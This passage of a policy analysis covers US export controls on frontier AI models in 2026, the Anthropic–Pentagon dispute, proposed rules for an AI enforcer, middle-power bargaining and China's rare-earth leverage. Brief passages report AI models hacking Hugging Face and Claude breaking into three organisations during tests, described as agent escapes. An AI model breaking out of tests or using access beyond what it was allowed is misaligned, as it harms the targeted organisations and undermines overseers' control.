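OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the government approved the release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

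It was fairly quick, but an outsider could not have understood it or judged its fairness. The two companies lost similar amounts of time, but OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order backed by penalties. Officials would attribute the difference to OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that refused. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

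The government was right to take the model's hacking skills seriously, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July. But controlling the customer list could not have prevented the break-in.

A foreign developer could learn little from either case about how to keep its own access. It would know that US officials worry about cyberattacks and like early briefings, but not what score a model needs or which changes satisfied them.

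### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when Lutnick's letter arrived, which made it harder to believe that the letter was only about safety. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

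On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

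Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled most of this unlawful on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

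In September, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different law. The judges ruled two to one that it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposes. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

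The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for buying AI from someone else, because an army can't fight with equipment whose maker might object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, while accepting that courts must still review national security decisions. But this argument doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude in its civilian business.

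The evidence is mixed on whether this dispute influenced the June order. Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, according to Rozenshtein. But Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. It probably would not have done either if it had been seeking revenge.

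Foreign governments can worry without knowing Washington's motive. They have seen it punish a company for keeping two safety restrictions, and an enforcer of safety rules would have to do the opposite. Foreign laboratories also have less legal protection than Anthropic. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a laboratory in Seoul that lost its chips after criticising American policy could not use the argument that won in California.

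### Rules for the enforcer

Rozenshtein and Rasser both want Congress to create a proper process. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models. It would have emergency powers written for that purpose and protection against industry influence. The same process would apply to every developer whose models raise comparable concerns.

A statute helps only if it limits the power it grants, because a law that let an official act whenever she saw fit would just make arbitrary power legal. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July with one Democratic and one Republican sponsor, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Tying the department's power to an incident is a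 real limit.

Published standards would make the decisions easier to predict and dispute. Since June, Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. It asks:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it.

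If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first question. The government might have scored it higher, but both sides would at least have had to argue about the same question. The companies shouldn't have the final say over the scale, because the scale would determine when a government may interrupt their sales.

Equal treatment would restrain the enforcer even more. If every model with the same score faced the same restriction, a president who wanted to hurt one company would also have to hurt American rivals whose models scored the same. Equal treatment would also rule out an enforcer exempt from its own rules, as in the worked example.

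American courts have a procedure that partly reconciles speed with notice and appeal. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI regulator could likewise suspend a model at once and give its reasons within two days, with the suspension ending after two weeks unless an independent panel confirmed it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend its order by 26 June, the day it began to relax the order.

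Customers should be able to appeal too, because developers may prefer to make a deal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by negotiating than by suing. That is sensible for one company, but if they all do it, no court will define the limits of the power. In June the challenge came from Legion, a small customer.

Allies could sit on the panel. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the "is informed" procedure did not require Commerce to ask for its opinion. According to Kessler, Commerce did not even need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. If allies voted only on extending a suspension, they could not delay an emergency order. Rasser also wants the United States and its allies to recognize each other's reviews. A model that had passed Britain's tests could then stay available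 there unless Washington produced new evidence against it.

### What a later president could undo

Each safeguard is only as credible as it is hard to remove.

| Safeguard | How Washington could undo it |
|---|---|
| Notice and appeal promised in an executive order | The president signs another order |
| Tests and equal treatment set by regulation | The agency stops enforcing the rule, then repeals it |
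| Limits and appeals set by statute | Congress repeals them, or the president relies on a different law |
| Allied seats or mutual recognition under an agreement | The president withdraws, perhaps after a notice period |
| Supplies that allies control themselves | Washington cannot undo this alone |

Regulations offer other countries little security. A new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework within months. International agreements are not much safer, because a president can leave them without a vote in Congress, as President Trump did in 2020 with the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

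A statute is stronger, but a president may try to go around it. In 1978, Congress declared that its new surveillance law and the criminal wiretap laws were the only legal ways to wiretap people in the United States. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorised wiretaps that those laws did not allow. An AI law would therefore need to close off the export-control route used in June, give foreign customers the right to sue, and set deadlines for the courts. Even then, the president could leave seats on the panel empty or cut its budget.

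Allies would be safest if they held something Washington could not switch off, such as their own chips or a copy of a model's weights in a secure data centre on their soil. But this would give thieves another target and weaken the enforcer's power to stop a dangerous model. An ally with its own copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it throughout June, even if Amazon's discovery had been as dangerous as Sacks said.

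## What allies and smaller countries stand to gain, lose and bargain for

The argument for a single enforcer also depends on other countries complying with American rules instead of opting out. Few could opt out entirely, because most rely on American chips, cloud services or models. But a government that complies can do so grudgingly, ask for something in return, or build alternatives in the meantime. It will choose based on what it would gain and lose from American enforcement.

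### What would change for other countries

The clearest gain for other countries would be protection from dangerous models without having to pay for the inspections. A small country could not provide this protection itself because it cannot stop a developer in Beijing or San Francisco.

Countries that followed the rules might also get steadier access to American models, which they can't count on now. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the June order cut off all foreigners. A published standard that guaranteed access to everyone who met it would be very valuable to those partners.

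The burden of compliance would fall unevenly. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would not have to pay for safety tests. But their data centre operators would have to check who rents their chips, and their officials would have to check the operators. Malaysia, for example, would do a lot of this checking to enforce rules about models built in other countries.

Governments would also lose some freedom to write their own rules. They could no longer attract developers with lax rules, as intended, but they might not be free to adopt stricter ones either. Washington already asks its partners for light regulation, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the United States could cut off a country's chips for having too few safety rules, it could also use that threat against a country it thought had too many.

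Every country that accepted the arrangement would depend more on its supplier. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples of such dependence. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Ukraine had no standing to compel him to activate it. This year, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the war in Iran at the White House's request.

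Foreign governments would have little say in how the United States set and enforced AI rules unless Washington gave them a seat on the body that wrote them. Without a seat, they would have to rely on what they could offer or withhold.

### Who has something to bargain with

Middle powers are countries with some weight in the AI supply chain or market but no leading frontier developer. A few control a chokepoint. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and South Korea produces high-bandwidth memory. Japan makes a significant share of the equipment in chip factories, according to Dada and colleagues in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider four futures and find chokepoints useful in almost all of them. Chokepoints matter most if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives,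 because Washington would have the motive and the means to ration access to those models.

Controlling a chokepoint in the chip supply chain does not make it easy to use as leverage. Suppose the Dutch government had stopped ASML's deliveries in June until Dutch hospitals got Fable 5 back. Chipmakers would have kept using the machines they already had, so American AI companies would not have been affected for months. ASML would have lost sales at once, and Washington could have blocked the American parts that ASML needs. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for their defence. The Economist notes that Trump has readily used allies' military dependence in negotiations and could one day use their dependence on AI too.

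These countries can more easily bargain over how much they help. China can get around American chip controls if the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan don't apply similar ones. France used this leverage in June, when it dropped its objections to the EU joining Pax Silica. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France had received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, such as those on ASML's machines. An enforcer of safety rules would need even more help of this kind, so it would have to offer more in return.

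The EU, India, the Gulf states, Canada and Norway have customers, electricity or sites for data centres. AI companies are short of computing power and will pay for it, so The Economist suggests that a country could offer sites in return for the same models Americans get. Speed matters in such deals because a nine-month delay hurts a data centre's finances almost as much as doubling its electricity bill for life. The average wait for a grid connection is two years in the United States, three in India and Britain, and three and a half in Germany.

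Hosting data centres gives a country less control than it seems to. A model running in Norway still belongs to its American developer, which must obey the US government. In June, Anthropic switched off its models for everyone, wherever the servers were. Data centres can also become military targets. This year, Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

Countries that are big customers have another kind of leverage, because model makers need foreign revenue. The Economist therefore expects these companies to lobby against American restrictions that hurt their buyers. In *When access to frontier AI becomes a geopolitical switch*, Ballesteros and Lundblad agree that this leverage works on companies but think it works less well on a government acting on security grounds. The events of June support their view, since Anthropic had strong commercial reasons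 to reopen its models and still needed 18 days to do so.

Most countries have neither a chokepoint in the AI supply chain nor much of a market for AI. Moldova and Kenya are examples. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are borderline cases because they have large populations but small roles in the supply chain. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes the problem these countries face as avoiding becoming "mere data mines, testing grounds, or surveillance customers" for another country's strategy. Their main asset is their ability to choose between suppliers. Washington wants them to choose American ones, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the US chance to influence that choice is probably shrinking.

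Open-weight models are the obvious fallback for these countries, and successful American enforcement could remove it. If the United States kept the strongest open-weight models off the internet, people in Kenya would be safer from hackers, but their government would have no alternative when an American supplier raised its prices or changed its terms.

### A worked bargain

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, and a better one strengthens its bargaining position. Suppose a deal between the United States and another country, covering chips, models, data centres and safety checks, would be worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the United States would get 60 and the other country 20. The deal creates a surplus of 20, and if they split it equally, the United States ends up with 70 and the other country with 30.

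In general, if the deal is worth V, the US outside option is u and the country's is c, the country gets c + (V − u − c) / 2, which simplifies to (V − u + c) / 2. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| | Deal | US outside option | Country's outside option | Country gets | US gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Country improves its own option | 100 | 60 | 35 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
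| Country worsens the US option | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Country makes the deal bigger | 120 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

A country can improve its fallback by building data centres that could run open-weight models if Washington cut off the closed ones, as The Economist recommends. The value of that fallback depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. With open models about three months behind, a tax office could switch to them without much trouble, but a cyber-defence agency could not, because attackers might be using better systems.

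A country can worsen the American option by making the United States need it more. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that middle powers should exploit the United States' need for their help in beating China. For instance, the Dutch could make their help with chip controls conditional on access to models. In the table, the country gains more from this than from improving its own option, but only because the change is 20 points instead of 15. A one-point change in either option is worth the same.

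Threats can backfire, though. If the country threatened American companies with tariffs and Washington threatened the same in return, each side's outside option might fall by 20. The country would then get (100 − 40 + 0) / 2 = 30, the same as before either threat, but it would have much more to lose if the talks failed.

Making the deal bigger is the only one of these moves that Washington has no reason to resist. Countries can do this by speeding up permits and grid connections. Norway and Canada are well placed because they have plenty of energy.

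A country's bargaining position can also weaken over time. If it moves its hospitals and factories onto American models and stops maintaining its alternatives, its outside option might fall from 20 to 10. It would then get 25 instead of 30 at the next negotiation, even if the United States had kept every promise.

### Europe after the June order

The European Commission reacted cautiously to the June order. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission was blunter in an action plan published on 7 July, warning that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". Sevenard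 and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, read this as an admission that writing rules for AI had not given Europe control of it.

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to negotiate access for "trusted partners" to the most advanced models, leading talks at the G7 summit in Évian and discussing options directly with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The EU was no more successful when it joined Pax Silica. Roberto Viola, who went to Washington to sign for the EU, made guaranteed access to American chips and models his first request, but Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal promise.

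European researchers disagreed about what to do instead. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe had to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that several European countries built together to compete with American companies. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers, arguing that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their model weights.

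Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said competing would be hard because Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind" in two years, and Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

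The sums support Röttger. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models. The group could afford this, since it is less than the largest American cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone. But Mistral's latest fundraising round, which The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) called "mega", raised only $3.5 billion. The Economist adds that governments have a poor record with such projects, citing Quaero, a largely forgotten Franco-German rival to Google announced in 2005.

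Contracts are much cheaper, but they cannot guarantee access when the US government orders a company to cut it off, which is when Europe most needs protection. Ballesteros and Lundblad suggest clauses on continued access, fallback access to essential assets if a service is withdrawn, and real penalties for interruptions. A penalty clause might have made Anthropic compensate its European customers in June, but it could not have kept Fable 5 running, because an American company must obey a US export order whatever its contracts say. Only a promise from the US government could protect that access, and Viola could not get one.

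The bargaining example helps explain why the two camps disagree. Suppose it costs 10 to raise a country's outside option from 20 to 35. If the deal with the United States holds, the country gains 7.5, less than it spent. If the deal collapses, it gains 15, because it falls back on 35 instead of 20. The investment pays off only if the chance of collapse is greater than one in three. People who want European models therefore need to believe either that Washington is very unreliable or that the models would cost less than Leicht thinks.

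Leicht has moved towards the pessimists. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he argues that the administration harmed allies in June without seriously considering the effect abroad. It wanted to shut down a model for domestic reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available. He still prefers to bind the American industry to allies through trade, but thinks no such tie can restrain an administration that acts on personal loyalties and short-term concerns.

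Reiners draws a more comforting conclusion from much the same facts. He argues that European fears of a "kill switch" were overblown because the order was a kneejerk response to an alleged security problem, and the White House could coerce its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He is probably right about the motive. But allies could at least have negotiated if Washington had been trying to extort something from them. Since nobody there was thinking about them, no concession would have helped. When officials order a cut-off within a day, allies' leverage is more likely to shorten it than to prevent it.

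European companies have mostly protected themselves by mixing AI suppliers, which is cheaper than what either camp proposes. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Qwen from China alongside several American and European models, and Renault also mixes Chinese, American and European suppliers, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The software company SAP has said that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Mixing suppliers protects a company against the loss of any one model, but it leaves Europe dependent on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights.

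Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects to the whole idea of trading data centres and industrial partnerships for access. She thinks giving American laboratories permits, cheap energy and tax breaks would let them capture European industry further. Her warning fits the earlier calculation in which a country's outside option falls from 20 to 10. It applies less to a country that insists on keeping its data and the ability to switch, which Ballesteros and Lundblad's contract terms are meant to secure.

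### Europe as an enforcer

Europe also polices American developers itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains.

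The first large cases are likely to concern last summer's break-ins. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly left the model connected to the real internet. The Commission sent both companies requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is studying the replies.

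Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market, and neither company was selling the models when they escaped, at least in the form under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the courts accept this reading, European law will cover experiments in Californian laboratories when their effects reach the European market.

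Americans had no vote on the AI Act, so they would then be in the same position as everyone else under an American enforcer. But the EU's procedure is better than the one Washington used in June. The law was public two years before the Commission could fine anyone under these provisions, and a company can answer the charges before paying and appeal to the EU's courts.

The Commission has weaker means of detection. It learned about the break-ins because the companies disclosed them, and companies may disclose less in future if it punishes them for what they report. The act makes hiding a serious incident a separate offence, but the Commission can enforce that only if someone discovers the incident.

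Its penalties are limited too. A company with sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, which it might accept as a cost of moving fast. A ban would hurt the company more, but it would also deprive Europeans of the models their leaders spent June trying to get back. Washington could retaliate against either a fine or a ban, given Trump's views on European technology law.

Even so, the companies replied to the requests, and both have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU has leverage because it can restrict access to a market of some 450 million people. Sevenard and Cook say that Europe confuses the capacity to make rules with the capacity to shape the future, and that may be true of building AI. But an American enforcer would still have to decide how to deal with the EU's rules. If it certified a model and the Commission then fined the developer over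 it, developers would face two enforcers with different standards. Mutual recognition of tests would be the simplest way to avoid this.

### What many governments want instead

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Norwegian-Finnish statement published on 21 September, calls for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement also calls on companies to give independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to make sure that every region has expertise and trusted evaluation. Its 22 original signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

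Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the text creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It directs its demand for mandatory tests at the companies and doesn't say who would enforce it. The proposed institution would bring governments together when a model became dangerous, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

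Even without the power to punish anyone, the proposed body would meet a need that an American enforcer would not. A Kenyan regulator could read a test report from a body in which Kenya had a voice, and ask for help understanding it.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the UN on 26 September by suggesting considering a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations for later, as the UN did with climate change. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and a meaningful stake for every state, not only those with the most advanced models or the most money.

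He also admitted that countries don't trust one another, so he proposed starting with science (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). Governments that disagree about rules could still develop comparable tests and warn each other quickly about serious incidents. Some of the institutions for this already exist, including a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The EU described the dialogue's first session as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

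The climate precedent suggests that binding international AI rules could take many years. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, entered into force only in 2005. Shared AI tests and incident reports could start much sooner because they need no ratification, and whoever later enforces the rules, whether the United States or another country, could use them.

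Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but the American licence requirement of November still applied to it. A small state in that situation has good reason to want rules that the strongest countries can't change on their own.

### Would a coalition hold together?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos in January, and many writers have since applied the idea to AI. Dada and colleagues argue that any single source of leverage is fragile, because a new technology could make it worthless or American power could overwhelm it. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Canada, France, Norway, Germany and Britain negotiated together, they could demand access to frontier models in return for what they jointly supply. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that they also share research costs. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues instead for small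 alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models.

But Washington could buy off one member at a time. Suppose five countries that host data centres each face the bargain described above. They agree to hold out together, which lowers the American outside option to 40 in each deal. Each member then gets 40, and the United States gets 60 from each, or 300 in all. Washington then offers one of them 45 to settle alone. If that is enough to restore its outside option of 60 with the rest, it gets 55 from the defector and 70 from each of the other four, or 335 in all. The defector gains 5, the United States gains 35, and the four remaining members lose 10 each.

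Washington can play countries off against one another only if they offer the same thing. A company looking for cheap electricity can build a data center in Norway, Canada or the Gulf, so countries that host data centers have the most to gain from acting together and the strongest temptation to make separate deals. Nobody can replace ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, but the Netherlands could stop ASML's deliveries on its own. A coalition would therefore help the Netherlands mainly by spreading the harm from American retaliation.

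Recent behaviour suggests that governments do feel this temptation. Of the four countries with chokepoints in the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch. India, France and Britain did not sign then either. In April the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but insisted this should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Many of these governments also belong to Pax Silica, where they negotiate with Washington as members of its group rather than as a bloc of their own.

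The coalition's members would also want different things from the United States. Taiwan cares most about its defence, the Gulf states want chips, and Germany wants to protect its manufacturers. If Washington offered Taiwan a security guarantee in return for leaving, no package of AI models from the other members could match it.

A coalition built around testing is more likely to last, because countries can join without giving up sales or risking American protection. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments promised in November to explore sharing methods for testing advanced models and to make their approaches to AI governance more compatible. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build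 and govern AI, and that the British government is considering a law on reporting serious incidents.

For now, however, testers depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Britain's AISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models, but The National reported in September that Anthropic had, for the first time, not given the institute access to its latest model. Middle powers could make such access a condition for selling to any of their governments. A developer might ignore one country that did this, but losing public-sector sales in 20 would be expensive. The countries would still have to be willing to do without a new model for a while, which is easier when another American company has submitted a similar one.

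Such a group could get its members better terms when they buy American AI. If the United States enforced the rules, most members would probably comply with those on chips, because refusing would leave them worse off, and would use several suppliers to spread their risks. They would resist rules that took away open-weight models or their ability to regulate American companies, because these are two of their few sources of bargaining power.

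Britain will have a chance to organise the middle powers when it takes over the G20 presidency next year. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could lead on global safeguards but needs the support of both the United States and China. Middle powers can refuse to buy an untested model, but they cannot inspect the American and Chinese laboratories that build the most capable ones.

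## China's leverage and likely response

The sixth premise of the argument for a single enforcer is that other countries would comply rather than leave. This premise matters most for China, because if Chinese laboratories ignored the rules, the rules would not constrain the strongest AI developers outside the United States.

China would have five main options:

1. Comply, and let Americans check.
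2. Require similar tests under Chinese law, but keep foreign inspectors out.
3. Build a rival system of chips, models and international rules.
4. Retaliate by withholding something the United States needs.
5. Bargain for rules that both countries write and follow.

China can combine these options, and it has already begun to build a rival system and prepare to retaliate.

### Licensing foreign goods for their rare earths

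Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for motors and weapons and in materials that coat chips with thin films. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

China began restricting exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and went much further on 9 October. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before selling certain foreign-made magnets, coating materials and parts to other foreign countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. For example, a Japanese company selling a $100 magnet to a Dutch machine maker would have needed Beijing's permission if the magnet contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

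The ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its control lists and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on items for making advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that the technical thresholds for chips nearly match those in American export controls on China. Beijing had also copied the foreign direct product rule's basic method of claiming authority over a foreign product because of what went into it.

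China would have had the same trouble detecting violations as Washington. Each seller had to declare to the next buyer how much of the item's value came from Chinese rare earths, so the system depended on honest reporting by factories that Chinese officials could not freely enter.

### The truce and its extension

President Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). He and Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China paused the October controls for a year, before the part on foreign-made goods was due to take effect on 1 December.

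In return, Washington halved a 20% tariff and postponed a new rule that put subsidiaries of Chinese companies on its export blacklist, according to Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*. Beijing had therefore used a threat over magnets to get relief from an American export control. Analysts at the investment bank Piper Sandler thought China had the upper hand, although the United States still refused to sell it Nvidia's most advanced chips.

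The truce has held despite complaints. In January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said rare-earth magnets were arriving as expected, with a "fulfillment rate in the 90s", according to Trivium China's *Cautious Optimism Springs Eternal* (2026). But magnet exports to the United States in the first half of the year were about 20% below their 2022 to 2024 average, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 24tv.ua's *Торгівельне перемир’я не спрацювало*. By early November Bessent was urging China to implement its commitments "fully and immediately". It is hard to prove that slow licensing breaches the truce, because a government can always say it is checking the paperwork.

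When the year ended, neither side wanted to resume the fight. On 9 November China extended its pause until 10 January 2027, and both countries extended other parts of the truce. A week later, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. China kept its controls suspended rather than restoring them in response. On 24 November it also extended until 27 January a separate pause on its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that licensing requirements and a prohibition on supplying the US military remain in force. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

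So rare earths give China a strong threat but no veto over American chip policy. The threat extends well beyond AI companies, because a magnet shortage can stop a car factory, and carmakers employ more voters than AI laboratories do. In the earlier payoff table, the United States gained from policing a rule it also followed only if its costs stayed below 4. If it cut off a Chinese laboratory for skipping a safety test, those costs would have to include a possible magnet shortage.

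China's leverage will also weaken over time. The October notice gave every buyer of Chinese magnets a reason to look for other suppliers, although new mines and refineries take years to build. For the next few years, neither country can quickly protect itself from the serious harm the other can do.

### Companies caught between two laws

China used the truce to prepare for the next dispute. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists China's new powers to investigate foreign governments and companies that disrupt Chinese supply chains. It also reports that China restricted exports to Japan in January and February, so the United States is not the only target.

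The Chinese measure most directly relevant to an American enforcer, introduced on 13 April 2026, allows China to act against a foreign state's "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) defines this as foreign measures that break international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, China can list those who carry out such measures as "malicious entities". Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the Ministry of Commerce has since issued its first blocking order, which forbids companies to comply with US sanctions.

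A data centre in Malaysia might rent chips to a Chinese laboratory. If Washington told it to drop the laboratory for skipping a safety test, it would risk losing its American chips by refusing and its Chinese business by obeying. Most data centres would probably still obey, since they cannot operate without chips. A company with factories in China might refuse, and Washington would then have to punish a firm whose only offence was to obey another country's law.

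### Open weights as strategy

China's most attractive offer to other countries is a good model that they can run themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that without models of this quality, China's proposals for governing AI would have little influence. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times by August.

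Open weights also make China look more dependable. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, writes in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that Washington's "confusing and rapidly changing policies" might make China seem the steadier partner. She cites the short-lived American controls on Anthropic's models as an example.

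But open weights are a poor chokepoint, because Beijing can withhold only future versions. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that the strategy is also expensive for the companies, because they cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download and fierce competition in China squeezes their profits further. If she is right, some of them may stop publishing their best weights for commercial reasons, whatever Washington does.

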